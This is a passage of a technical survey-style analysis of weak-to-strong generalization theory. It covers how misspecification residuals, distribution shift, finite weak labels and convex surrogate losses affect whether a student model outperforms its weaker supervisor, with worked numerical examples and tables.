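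Xu and colleagues give one setting in which D goes to zero while the misfit does not. The supervisor is a linear function of the input with random Gaussian weights, each of variance B. The student is a ridge regression on a layer of random features that grows much wider than the input. The ratio of weakly labelled inputs to input dimensions tends to some γ₂ below 1. The misfit and the gain then both tend to B(1 − γ₂), which is 0.1 when B = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.5.

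This example has less to do with concepts than it might seem. As the number of dimensions grows, the length of the average weight vector stays bounded, so the average supervisor's output shrinks towards zero. Nearly all of the supervisor's output is then noise that changes from run to run, and the student gains because it cannot learn all of that noise from its few inputs.

For cross-entropy, the bound has the same form, but D compares log-probabilities. These can differ greatly when a model is confident, so a residual that barely changes the probabilities can still make the error term large.

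### When the supervisor's errors come from label noise

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) explicitly models the randomness of the supervisor. The supervisor is a linear head on its own features, trained on m true labels with noise of variance σ². The student then trains a linear head on n weak labels. (The paper calls these sample sizes n and N, respectively.) Both models use ordinary least squares.

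In the paper, ρ_s is the residual size ε, and ρ_w is the corresponding error of the best head on the supervisor's features. The paper calls both approximation errors, and assumes that ρ_s is smaller than ρ_w and that their sum is far below σ².

Three dimensions determine how much noise the student inherits. The supervisor's features span d_w dimensions and the student's span d_s. A third number, here d_o, measures the overlap between the two feature subspaces and lies between 0 and the smaller of the two dimensions. For Gaussian features and m greater than d_w + 1, the variances are exactly

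supervisor's variance = σ² · d_w / (m − d_w − 1),

student's variance = σ² · [d_o + (d_s/n)(d_w − d_o)] / (m − d_w − 1).

Noise in the supervisor's training labels causes small errors in its weights in all d_w dimensions. The student can express the errors that lie in the overlap, so it copies them no matter how many weak labels it trains on. The errors outside the overlap act like random noise in the student's labels and mostly average out, leaving only a fraction d_s/n of them.

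The rest of the error is bias, which remains even after averaging over the noise. The theorem gives

student's bias ≤ supervisor's bias + ρ_s.

Subtracting the student's total error from the supervisor's gives a guaranteed gain of

G ≥ σ² (d_w − d_o)(1 − d_s/n) / (m − d_w − 1) − ρ_s.

The residual enters the bound linearly, not through a square root. This matches the second exact formula for linear heads, and the first term here is the noise part of the supervisor's error outside V. The bound ignores any bias the supervisor has outside V, so it can underestimate the gain.

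The assumption that ρ_s + ρ_w is far below σ² justifies treating variance as the dominant part of the error, but the proof doesn't use it. The bound compares ρ_s with the variance that the student removes, rather than with σ², and that variance shrinks as the supervisor gets more true labels.

This can fail, for example, when σ² = 1, ρ_s = 0.01 and ρ_w = 0.02, so that the approximation errors add up to 3% of the noise. The dimensions in this example, d_w = 200, d_s = 100 and d_o = 10, come from one of the paper's simulations, and weak labels are assumed to be unlimited. The supervisor's bias is ρ_w · (1 + d_w/(m − d_w − 1)).

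| True labels m for the supervisor | Supervisor's error | Student's error, at most | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 2,201 | 0.122 | 0.037 | 0.085 |
| 20,201 | 0.0302 | 0.0307 | −0.0005 |

The residual is 1% of the noise variance in every row, which hardly matters at 401 labels. At 19,201 labels, the variance the student removes has fallen to 0.01, and the guarantee disappears. The same effect appears in the paper's lower bound on the share of the performance gap recovered, which multiplies ρ_s/σ² by (m − d_w − 1)/d_w. At 20,201 labels the multiplier is 100, so this term alone cancels the bound.

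In simulations by Dong and colleagues, the student reliably beat the supervisor when σ² was 0.01, given enough weak labels. The approximation errors totaled less than 0.0004. When they lowered σ² to 0.0004, the student sometimes failed to beat the supervisor.

A negative bound doesn't prove that the student is worse. If the residual depends on something that neither model represents, it adds the same amount to both errors and cancels in the comparison, but the bound still subtracts ρ_s. The subtraction reflects a real disadvantage if the supervisor's features capture what the student's miss. A developer who knows only ρ_s and ρ_w can't tell which case applies.

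The Gaussian assumption also limits which residuals the exact formula covers. If the target and the student's features are jointly Gaussian, a residual uncorrelated with the features is also independent of them, so it must come from information the features lack. This excludes a target such as x₁x₂, a nonlinear combination of features the student already has. The paper also bounds the variance up to a constant for non-Gaussian features. However, the proof still treats uncorrelated features as independent, which is not generally true outside the Gaussian case, so I would not read much into the exact factor d_s/n there.

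It is also unclear whether variance dominates in practice. Xu and colleagues estimated the bias and variance of language-model students on a sentiment task and found that the bias was much larger. They fine-tuned whole models, so their bias estimate does not measure ρ_s, but it suggests that negligible approximation error is a special case.

### When the supervisor's errors come from a small network

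*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) assumes no label noise. Both models are two-layer networks with a random, frozen bottom layer, so each is a trained linear head on random features. The supervisor has few hidden units and reaches the lowest error possible with them, so its only error comes from its limited width. The student has far more units, and the main theorems let their number go to infinity.

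The student in these theorems has no residual, but it can also represent the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so any gain has to come from stopping training early. Gradient descent first fits the directions in which the features vary most, and the theorems assume targets that lie in those directions. Much of the supervisor's error lies in directions that gradient descent fits later. In the paper's simulations, students that trained for too long ended up with the same error as their supervisors.

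Errors here are scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, and L is the supervisor's error. For linear networks whose inputs have k dominant directions, with a linear target that depends only on those directions, the student's error is at most of order kL², up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a target that is an even polynomial, possibly plus a linear function, the corresponding bound is L^1.49. The ReLU bound assumes that certain functions of the inputs behave as if they were Gaussian, which is widely tested but unproven. The paper describes the exponent as probably loose, and its simulations with a linear target gave 1.85.

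In another theorem, the supervisor's error L does not vanish as the networks grow, and the student's error is at most 100L². This bound is smaller than L only when L is below 0.01, so with the stated constant, the theorem guarantees a gain only for supervisors that are already very accurate.

No student of this kind can do better than order L². This limit holds for any features in the two models, whether random or pretrained, as long as the supervisor is the best head on its own features and shrinking the student's predictions towards zero does not bring them closer to the weak labels. Early-stopped gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and ordinary least squares all satisfy this second, mild condition.

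A short geometric argument shows where the square comes from. Because the supervisor is the best head on its features, its error is orthogonal to its labels, and the average of g² and the product ⟨f, g⟩ both equal 1 − L. The condition on the student means that the average of s² is at most ⟨s, g⟩. Equivalently, s lies in a ball centred at g/2 with radius √(1 − L)/2. The target is at a distance of √(1 + 3L)/2 from the centre, so

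student's error ≥ ¼ · (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))².

For small L, the right-hand side is close to L². The student's error is at least 0.0092 when the supervisor's error is 0.1, and at least 0.65 when the supervisor's error is 0.9, which is only slightly better than always outputting zero.

The toy case comes very close to this limit. Let the target be x and the supervisor's only feature be √0.9·x + √0.1·v. The supervisor's best head is g = 0.9x + 0.3v, which has an error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The student's only feature is x, so it learns 0.9x and has an error of 0.01, which is the square of the supervisor's error.

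Since ε is a floor on the student's error, a student trained by a supervisor with error 0.1 can reach an error of about 0.01 only if the residual is no larger than 0.01. The requirement gets stricter as supervisors improve. At a supervisor error of 0.01, the quadratic rate calls for a student error of about 0.0001, so a residual of 0.001 would be ten times too large.

The lower bound can fail if the supervisor is not the best head on its features. For example, a supervisor that outputs x + 0.5v for the target x has an error of 0.25, but the student learns x perfectly. This supervisor is not optimal, because multiplying its labels by 0.8 would reduce its error to 0.2. Such a supervisor may even be a better teacher than the optimal one, because it gives the shared feature its full weight, whereas the student would learn only 0.8x from the scaled labels.

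### No residual, or no linear heads

Some theories assume that the target is exactly linear in the student's features. Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) does this for classification, with data that vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. According to Dong and colleagues, the analysis finds a transition between successful weak-to-strong learning and random guessing as the problem grows. Because the residual is assumed to be zero, the result doesn't show how large a residual the student would tolerate.

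Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) does not assume linearity. It studies classification and replaces realizability with a condition on neighbouring inputs, called expansion. Roughly, any sizeable set of inputs that the supervisor mislabels must have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The student must also be robust, meaning it usually gives neighbouring inputs the same answer.

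Suppose the inputs come in groups of ten near-duplicates with the same true label, and the student always gives one answer per group. If the supervisor mislabels three inputs in every group, the student that best fits the weak labels gives each group its majority label and makes no mistakes. This holds however the true label depends on the student's features, provided the student can assign one answer to each group. If the supervisor instead mislabels every input in three out of every ten groups, it makes the same number of mistakes, but the student copies all of them. The expansion condition rules out this second supervisor because its mistakes have no correctly labelled neighbours.

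A student that answers differently on near-duplicates can fit some of the supervisor's mistakes, so failures of robustness play part of the role that the residual plays for linear heads. A developer can check for these failures without true labels by comparing the student's answers on similar inputs. Expansion is harder to check because it depends on where the supervisor is wrong.

The table compares the bounds by what they require and by how a failure of linearity shows up.

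| Work | What it assumes about the target | Where a misspecification term appears | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues, squared loss | Within ε of a convex class of heads | O(√ε), subtracted from the misfit | The guarantee disappears once the term exceeds the misfit |
| Yao and colleagues, reversed KL | Within ε of a convex class, measured in KL after rescaling outputs | O(√ε), subtracted from the misfit | Same as above |
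| Yao and colleagues on KL and Yao and colleagues on f-divergences, two-sided bounds | No linearity or realizability | Nowhere; the error changes by at most O(√M) | The bounds still hold, but they never guarantee a gain |
| Xu and colleagues | No linearity or realizability | In D, the distance from the average supervisor; for squared loss the term is 2√(student's error × D) | The guarantee is lost if heads cannot nearly express the average supervisor |
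| Dong and colleagues | Approximation errors far below the label noise | ρ_s, subtracted linearly from the variance removed | No guaranteed gain once ρ_s exceeds the variance removed |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Simple targets that a very wide student can express | None at infinite width | The student's error is at least ε, so the quadratic rate needs ε of order L² or less |
| Wu and Sahai | Exactly linear in the student's features | None | The theorem does not apply |
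| Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan | No linearity; mislabelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours | In the student's failures of robustness | The student can copy errors that fill a whole neighbourhood |

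## When does a small residual erase the gain?

A student can end up worse than its supervisor even when a linear head captures 99% of the target. Under squared loss, the simplest case is a supervisor that predicts the nonlinear part of the target correctly. The student cannot represent that part, so training discards it.

### A supervisor that knows the nonlinear part

Take the running example again, where the target is x + 0.1v, the student's only feature is x, and ε is 0.01. Let the supervisor be x + bv. The student is then x whatever b is, and its error is always 0.01. The supervisor's error is (b − 0.1)² and the misfit is b², so

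G = (b − 0.1)² − 0.01 = b(b − 0.2).

| Supervisor's weight b on v | Misfit | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | −0.0075 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The student does worse than the supervisor for every b between 0 and 0.2. At b = 0.1 the supervisor is perfect. At b = 0.2 the two do equally well, because the supervisor overestimates v by exactly as much as the student underestimates it.

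At the tie, the misfit M is four times the residual size ε. This is the earlier threshold, above which the gain cannot reach zero. A tiny residual can therefore cancel only a small predicted gain. If ε is 0.0001, the largest misfit it can cancel is 0.0004.

This can happen even when the supervisor is inaccurate overall. In an example from Li and Cai, the student's features are x₁ and x₂, the target is 0.5x₁ + v, and the supervisor is 2x₁ + x₂ + v. The supervisor has the correct coefficient on v, but its coefficients on x₁ and x₂ are far off, which gives it an error of 3.25. The student keeps all of that error and also omits v, which raises its error to 4.25. The gain is therefore −1, although the misfit is 1.

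The loss goes away if the supervisor makes other mistakes that the student can't copy and that outweigh the residual. Suppose the supervisor is x + 0.1v + 0.2w, where w is another independent coordinate missing from the student's features. The supervisor's error is now 0.04 and the student's is still 0.01, so the gain is 0.03.

Improving the supervisor can also erase the gain. If better training reduces the 0.2w to 0.05w, the supervisor's error falls to 0.0025 and the gain becomes −0.0075, although the student is the same function as before. The training was worthwhile, but the developer should now use the supervisor's labels directly.

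Adding v to the student's features would also prevent the loss, but the student would then copy the supervisor's labels in full. The gain would rise from −0.01 to 0 when b is 0.1 but fall from 0.15 to 0 when b is 0.5.

### A residual concentrated on rare inputs

The residual size is an average over inputs, so it can be small because the residual is small on every input or because it is large on only a few. The guarantee is the same in both cases, but if the mix of inputs changes, the average stays small in the first case and can become large in the second.

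Suppose the target is x + v on 1% of inputs, chosen independently of x, v and w, and x on the rest. The student's only feature is still x, so the best head is x, the residual is v on the chosen 1% and zero elsewhere, and ε is 0.01. If the supervisor's label is the target plus 0.5w, the student learns x.

On average, the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the student's is 0.01, so the gain is 0.24. The misfit is 0.26, well above 4ε, so the guarantee applies. But on the rare inputs, the supervisor's error is still 0.25 while the student's is 1, so the gain is −0.75.

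If rare inputs make up a share p of the data, the gain is 0.25 − p.

| Share of rare inputs | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1 | −0.75 |

The gain reaches zero when a quarter of the inputs are of the rare kind, while the misfit rises. A developer monitoring the disagreement between student and supervisor after deployment would see it double between the first row and the third, which would be a good sign under realizability. Retraining on the new mix does not help, because the student learns x for any p.

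Ruling this out requires a limit on how much the mix of inputs can change. If no kind of input becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the average of r² after deployment is at most Cε. The student in this example is also the best head for every mix, so the earlier threshold applies with the new quantities, and the student is certain to be better as long as the misfit on deployment inputs exceeds 4Cε. With C = 5, the misfit is 0.30 and 4Cε is 0.20, so the guarantee holds. It ends when the rare inputs reach one twelfth of the data, well before the gain disappears.

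### A better head that least squares passes over

In the example above, every head has an error of at least 1 on the rare inputs. A change of inputs can also hurt when a good head exists but training doesn't choose it. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) call this misspecification amplification in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*.

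They assume that some predictor in the class is within ε∞ of the target on every input, which is much stronger than assuming a small average error. That predictor's squared error is at most ε∞² whatever the deployment inputs are. Least squares may still prefer another predictor, and they show that even with unlimited data, the squared error of the one it chooses can come arbitrarily close to C·ε∞² after deployment. With C = 100 and ε∞ = 0.05, that is 0.25, when a predictor with an error of 0.0025 was available. Their proof uses a class of two predictors. One has moderate errors everywhere. The other has no error on most inputs but large errors on inputs that become common in deployment, and least squares chooses it because its average error in training is very slightly lower.

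The same thing can happen with linear heads. Suppose the student has one feature z, equal to 1 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the remaining 1%, and that heads have the form cz with no constant term. The target is z + 0.1 on the common inputs and z − 0.1 on the rare ones. The head with c = 1 is off by 0.1 everywhere. With perfect labels, least squares gives c ≈ 1.045, because raising c slightly above 1 reduces the error on the common inputs.

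| Head | Mean squared error in training | Squared error on common inputs | Squared error on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| c ≈ 1.045 (least squares) | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.299 |

The feature is ten times larger on the rare inputs, so a small change in c changes the prediction ten times as much there. The chosen head has a lower average error but about thirty times the squared error on the rare inputs. The earlier result, that a student can be worse than its supervisor by at most ε, holds only for the distribution of inputs the student was trained on. Here ε is 0.006, and the student's loss on the rare inputs is 0.30.

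A distribution shift also makes the cross term between s − Pf and r nonzero, because the two are orthogonal only under the training distribution. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), which studies how to choose training inputs for misspecified models, treats this correlation as a separate part of the error, called error amplification or de-amplification depending on its sign.

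This term can be large. Suppose an imperfect supervisor shifts the student's coefficient in the last example by 0.05, up or down. The average training error is the same in both cases, 0.011, but the squared error on the rare inputs is 1.10 after an upward shift and 0.002 after a downward one.

Amortila and colleagues propose a remedy called disagreement-based regression. It compares each candidate predictor with every rival, but only on the inputs where the two differ by more than a set threshold, and picks the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. In the example with perfect labels, a suitable threshold is 3ε∞ = 0.3. The heads with c = 1 and c ≈ 1.045 differ by about 0.045 on common inputs and 0.45 on rare ones, so only the rare inputs count, and c = 1 has much lower error on those. The error after deployment is then at most 17ε∞², plus a term that shrinks as the number of labels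 grows. The constant is large, and they say the method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable as written.

### Which of these assumptions hold in weak-to-strong training

The assumptions carry over only in part.

| Assumption | In the example with 1% rare inputs | In weak-to-strong training generally |
|---|---|---|
| The target stays fixed and only the mix of inputs changes | Holds | Plausible for many tasks |
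| Labels equal the target on average, given the input | Holds, because 0.5w acts as independent noise | Fails when the supervisor has systematic errors |
| No input becomes more than C times as common | Holds, with C = 25 at the point where the gain vanishes | Depends on deployment |
| Some head is within ε∞ of the target on every input | Holds only with ε∞ = 1, which is too large to be useful | Does not follow from a small ε |
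| Labels and predictions are bounded, and the class is finite | Labels are bounded after rescaling, but the class of linear heads is infinite | Same |

The last row is mostly a technicality, and Amortila and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed. The fourth row is the important one because the residual size in the weak-to-strong theorems is a mean square under the training distribution. Amortila and colleagues point out that with misspecification measured this way, no method that outputs a member of the class can avoid amplification in general. A better training algorithm therefore would not fix the example with 1% rare inputs, and the student would need other features.

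The second row limits the remedy even when a uniformly good head exists. If the supervisor has systematic errors, the labels come from the supervisor's function g, and disagreement-based regression would keep the student close to g instead of to the target. A useful guarantee would need a head within a small ε∞ of g on every input, but the misfit would then be at most ε∞², so there would be very little gain.

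*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a different penalty for nonlinearity. A learner must find the best of many actions, whose rewards are within ε∞ of a linear function of d features. If it chooses its queries well, it can estimate every reward to within ε∞(1 + √(2d)), and the number of queries it needs grows only slightly faster than d. For some feature sets, reducing the error to around ε∞ takes exponentially many queries in d. With ε∞ = 0.1 and d = 100, the error bound is about 1.5, fifteen times the uniform residual.

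This √d factor does not weaken the weak-to-strong theorems. As Lattimore and colleagues note, it does not arise in ordinary supervised learning, where the learner is judged by its average error on inputs from the training distribution. I expect it would matter if a developer used the student to pick the highest-scoring option from a very large set, as people do with reward models, because this favours inputs where the student's prediction is too high.

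Their proof suggests choosing which inputs to label. The factor is only √d because the learner chooses inputs that leave no direction of the features poorly covered. Random inputs don't guarantee this coverage, but weak labels are usually easy to get, so a developer can often choose the inputs instead. In the example with z, training on the rare inputs alone gives c = 0.99, and the student's error is then at most 0.11 on any input.

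*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies distribution shift within weak-to-strong training when inputs fall into groups. It splits the student's error into a part from label noise and a part from spurious correlations. The second part arises when the groups' proportions differ between the training and test data.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier shift, between the supervisor's training data and the student's. They trained the supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label corrupted ones, then trained and tested the student on corrupted images. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. An unfamiliar domain makes the supervisor's labels worse, but under realizability, squared loss and unlimited labels,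 no supervisor error could make the student less accurate than its supervisor, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. The experiment measured classification accuracy but not a residual, so we can't tell which one.

### Too few weak labels

So far we have assumed that the student has unlimited weak labels. With a limited number, its fitted head differs from the ideal s, which adds an error that can combine with the residual.

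Let the student have d Gaussian features with mean zero, let n be the number of weak labels, and suppose that the misfit vector q has mean zero and is independent of the features. To the student, each weak label then looks like a linear function of the features plus noise of variance M. The expected cost of fitting such data by ordinary least squares is known exactly, as Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, notes. It is

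fitting cost = M · d/(n − d − 1).

The fitted head is correct on average, so this cost simply adds to the student's expected error, and

expected gain = M − 2⟨q, r⟩ − M · d/(n − d − 1).

Suppose d = 100, n = 401 and M = 0.09, and let the residual be one third of the misfit vector, r = q/3, so that ε = 0.01. The alignment term is 0.03, so the residual reduces the gain by 0.06. Fitting to a finite number of labels reduces it by another 0.09 × 100/300 = 0.03, which leaves no gain. The gain would be 0.03 with unlimited labels and 0.06 with no residual.

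| Weak labels n | Fitting cost | Expected gain if r = 0 | Expected gain if r = q/3 | Gain is certain on average if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.090 | 0 | −0.060 | – |
| 251 | 0.060 | 0.030 | −0.030 | 0.0025 |
| 401 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1,101 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.021 | 0.0182 |
| 10,101 | 0.001 | 0.089 | 0.029 | 0.0221 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.0225 |

The last column comes from inserting the fitting cost into the earlier threshold. Writing κ for d/(n − d − 1), the condition ε < M/4 becomes

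ε < (1 − κ)² · M/4, for κ below 1.

With 401 labels, κ is one third, and the tolerable residual is less than half its value with unlimited labels. With 201 labels (2d + 1 in general), there is no expected gain even if the target is exactly linear.

A developer may not notice the problem from the misfit. In the example with 401 labels, the fitted student's mean squared disagreement with the supervisor on fresh inputs is M plus the estimation error, or 0.12. Applying the misfit theorem to this number would appear to guarantee a gain of 0.12, but the expected gain is zero, because estimation error raises the measured disagreement and lowers the gain. On the training inputs, the disagreement is only about 0.068, because the student has partly fitted the noise there. This is closer to the true gain only by accident, since it is still too high and is unrelated to the residual.

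Using more weak labels or fewer features removes this failure. With d features, reducing the estimation error to a tenth of the misfit takes 11d + 1 labels. This is 1,101 labels for 100 features and 45,057 for 4,096, which is feasible when a model supplies the labels but perhaps not when people do. The estimation error falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of labels, much faster than the fourth-root terms in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues.

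Gaussian features are close to the best case. Mourtada proves that with independent noise the added error is at least M · d/(n − d + 1) for any distribution of the features. In the example, this bound is 0.0298, and the value for Gaussian features is 0.03. The added error can be much larger when a few inputs have an outsized influence on the fit, as the rare inputs did in the example with z.

It is a stronger assumption that the misfit vector is independent of the features, because then whatever the student failed to copy depends on information its features lack. If q is instead a nonlinear function of those features, the formula can be far off. Suppose the student has a single Gaussian feature x and q is a multiple of x³ − 3x, which is orthogonal to x. For large n, the error from fitting is seven times what the formula gives, because q is largest on the inputs that influence the fit most.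 With 100 features and a q that depends on only one of them in this way, the error is only 6% higher than the formula gives.

More weak labels help here because the student can't express q however many labels it sees. If the student can express the supervisor's errors, more labels may hurt instead. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student and supervisor with the same features and an exactly linear target. With at least as many labels as features, the student reproduces its supervisor, and the gain is zero. With fewer labels, many heads fit the labels perfectly, and the student uses the one with the smallest weights, which loses some of the supervisor's signal and some of its noise.

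Whether this trade is favourable depends on the features. If they are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the student keeps on average a fraction n/d of both the signal and the error, so it gains only when the supervisor is worse than always predicting zero. If the variances differ, the student tends to keep the high-variance directions and may lose more error than signal. For variances that decay as a power law, Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate which numbers of labels give a gain. Depending on the decay rate and the noise, the gain can occur at every number below the number of features, in a single range, or in two ranges with a loss in between. They also cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples beyond some point shrank the student's advantage towards zero.

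## Is the guarantee more fragile for yes-or-no labels?

Many concepts that matter for weak-to-strong training are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code is safe. If we write yes as 1 and no as −1, the squared-loss theorems apply unchanged. But they bound squared error, while developers usually want accuracy, the share of inputs on which the prediction has the right sign.

A student can have lower squared error than its supervisor but also lower accuracy, even when the target is exactly linear in the student's features. Let the target be x, which is 1 or −1, and let 19% of inputs form a special group. One of the student's features equals x on ordinary inputs and 0 on special ones, and the other equals 0 on ordinary inputs and x on special ones. The supervisor is right on every ordinary input but wrong on 10 of every 19 special ones, chosen independently of x, so it is 90% accurate.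 The student has one weight for the whole special group, so it averages the supervisor's labels there and outputs −x/19. This has the wrong sign on every special input, so the student is only 81% accurate. Its squared error is 0.21, compared with the supervisor's 0.40, and the gain of 0.19 equals the misfit, as it must under the theorem.

When the true labels are 1 and −1, a prediction with the wrong sign is off by at least 1, so the student's error rate is at most its mean squared error. A supervisor that outputs only 1 and −1 is off by 2 whenever it is wrong, so its mean squared error is four times its error rate. A lower squared error therefore guarantees that the student is more accurate than the supervisor only if it is less than a quarter of the supervisor's.

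### A 99% accurate rule and a 1% accurate head

A concept is 99% linearly separable if some linear head gives the right sign on 99% of inputs. This is a much weaker condition than a small squared residual, because it doesn't constrain the size of the predictions.

Suppose the student has one feature x and heads of the form cx. On 99% of inputs, x is 1 or −1 and the label is the sign of x. On the other 1%, x is 100 or −100 and the label is the opposite sign. (Both signs are equally likely in each group, so a constant term would not help.) Every head with a positive c is 99% accurate. But the slope that least squares chooses is the average of x times the label, divided by the average of x²:

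c = (0.99 − 0.01 × 100) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 10,000) = −0.01/100.99 ≈ −0.0001.

The slope is negative, so this head is right only on the outliers and is 1% accurate.

Suppose a supervisor flips 10% of the labels at random. The second column of the table shows what happens if we cap the feature at ±1 and change nothing else.

| Quantity | Original feature | Feature capped at ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual size ε | 1.00 | 0.040 |
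| Misfit | 1.00 | 0.385 |
| Supervisor's squared error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Student's squared error | 1.00 | 0.078 |
| Gain | −0.60 | 0.322 |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Student's accuracy | 1% | 99% |

The first column is consistent with the regression theorem. The theorem guarantees a gain only when ε is below a quarter of the misfit, which is 0.25 here, but the residual is almost the whole target. The student's loss of 0.60 is also within the cap of ε.

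With the capped feature, an outlier counts no more than any other input. The residual is then below the threshold of 0.096, and the student's squared error is 80% lower than the supervisor's, which is enough to guarantee that the student is more accurate.

Dividing each input by its own magnitude works equally well here, but dividing every input by 100 does not help because the head's weight becomes 100 times as large. The slope turns negative when the outliers are more than 99 times as large as the common inputs, whatever the units.

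The random flips don't lower the student's accuracy in this example. On average, they multiply each label by 0.8. Least squares is linear in the labels, so the flips also multiply the slope by 0.8, which doesn't change its sign. A student trained on true labels would also be 1% accurate. More generally, with least squares and unlimited labels, flipping labels at a uniform rate below one half never changes the student's accuracy.

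Flips that depend on the input can change the sign of the slope. Suppose the outliers are at ±50, so that true labels give a positive slope and a 99% accurate student. If the supervisor mislabels a quarter of the common inputs and none of the outliers, the average of x times the label is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 50 = −0.005. The slope is then negative, so the student is only 1% accurate even though its supervisor is 75% accurate.

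### How badly convex losses can fail

Developers usually train classifiers with a loss that depends on the margin. The margin is the label times the prediction, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Examples are the logistic loss and the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero once the margin exceeds 1. Both losses are convex and slope downwards where the margin is zero.

Neither would help with the outliers at ±100. At c = 0, the derivative of the average loss with respect to c is the loss's slope at zero multiplied by the average product of x and the label. Both factors are negative, so the derivative is positive and the average loss falls as c drops below zero. Minimizing any convex loss of this kind therefore gives a negative slope c.

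Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, use the same construction to prove that, for any convex loss and any ν above zero, some linear rule can have an error rate of ν while the head that minimises the loss has an error rate arbitrarily close to 1. Their outliers are at ±1 and the other inputs are very close to zero, so all the features are bounded.

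They then require the good rule to have a margin. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and a head with weights of length at most B achieves a margin of 1 on all but a fraction ν of them. Total failure is still possible once ν reaches 1/(B + 1). If we rescale the earlier example so that the outliers are at ±1, B is 100 and the threshold is about 0.99%, just below the 1% of inputs that are outliers.

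For smaller ν, the head that minimises the hinge loss has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. The good rule's loss is zero wherever it achieves the margin and at most B + 1 elsewhere, so its average loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's average loss can't be higher, and its error rate is at most its average loss because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake.

For any convex loss, the worst-case error rate is at least half of this bound, up to an error rate of one half. Losses that rise more steeply do worse when B is large. For the squared hinge loss, the worst case grows at least as fast as B² until it reaches 1/8, and Ben-David and colleagues say that squared loss behaves similarly. With B = 1,000 and ν = 0.001%, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most about 1%, while the squared hinge loss can produce an error rate of at least 7.8%.

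### Random flips on perfectly separable data

In the outlier examples, even the best rule makes some mistakes. Long and Servedio (2010) show in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a convex loss can also fail when a linear rule is right on every input. Boosters are algorithms that combine many simple classifiers into a weighted vote, often by minimising a convex loss.

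Their data have two features and four examples, all with the true label yes:

- one "large margin" example at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two "penalizers", both at (γ, −γ)

The first feature alone classifies all four correctly. Suppose each label is then flipped with a fixed probability between 0 and one half. For every such probability and every smooth convex loss that slopes downwards at margin zero and falls to zero as the margin grows, there is a γ for which the minimiser misclassifies both penalizers. The heads have no constant term, but a constant would not help if the mirror image of each example were added with the label no.

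For the logistic loss with 10% of labels flipped, γ = 0.05 is small enough.

| Head | Weights | Average loss on the noisy labels | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head overall | (2.92, 3.54) | 0.541 | 50% |
| Best head using only the first feature | (3.04, 0) | 0.564 | 100% |

A large weight on the first feature would classify the three small examples confidently, but it would incur a large loss whenever the large-margin example has a flipped label. The head therefore keeps that weight moderate and uses the second feature to fit the small examples. The puller has a much larger value on that feature than the penalizers do, so it has more influence on the fit. Without flips, logistic regression classifies all four examples correctly because it can keep increasing the weights without raising the loss.

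Least squares fails on these data even with true labels, although the concept is perfectly separable. It misclassifies the penalizers whenever γ is below 1/12, and at γ = 0.05 the residual size is 0.60. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a convex loss never fails on separable data if it slopes downwards at zero. This is true of losses that keep falling towards zero as the margin grows, but squared loss is an exception because it also penalises margins above 1.

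Common forms of regularisation don't prevent the failure. Long and Servedio show that, after a suitable rotation of the data, a booster can reach the bad head in its first step, so stopping early doesn't help. They also show how to construct data, for any limit on the sum of the absolute weights fixed in advance, on which the booster misclassifies nearly half the examples. They leave open whether a limit chosen after seeing the data could work, but suspect it could not.

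They also ran an experiment with 21 features, each equal to 1 or −1, in which a simple majority vote of the features always gives the correct label. After they flipped 10% of the labels, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, three boosters that minimise convex losses. The majority vote would have an error of about 10% on the same noisy data. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examined the same problem and found that LogitBoost gave each penalizer little weight compared with the mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers.

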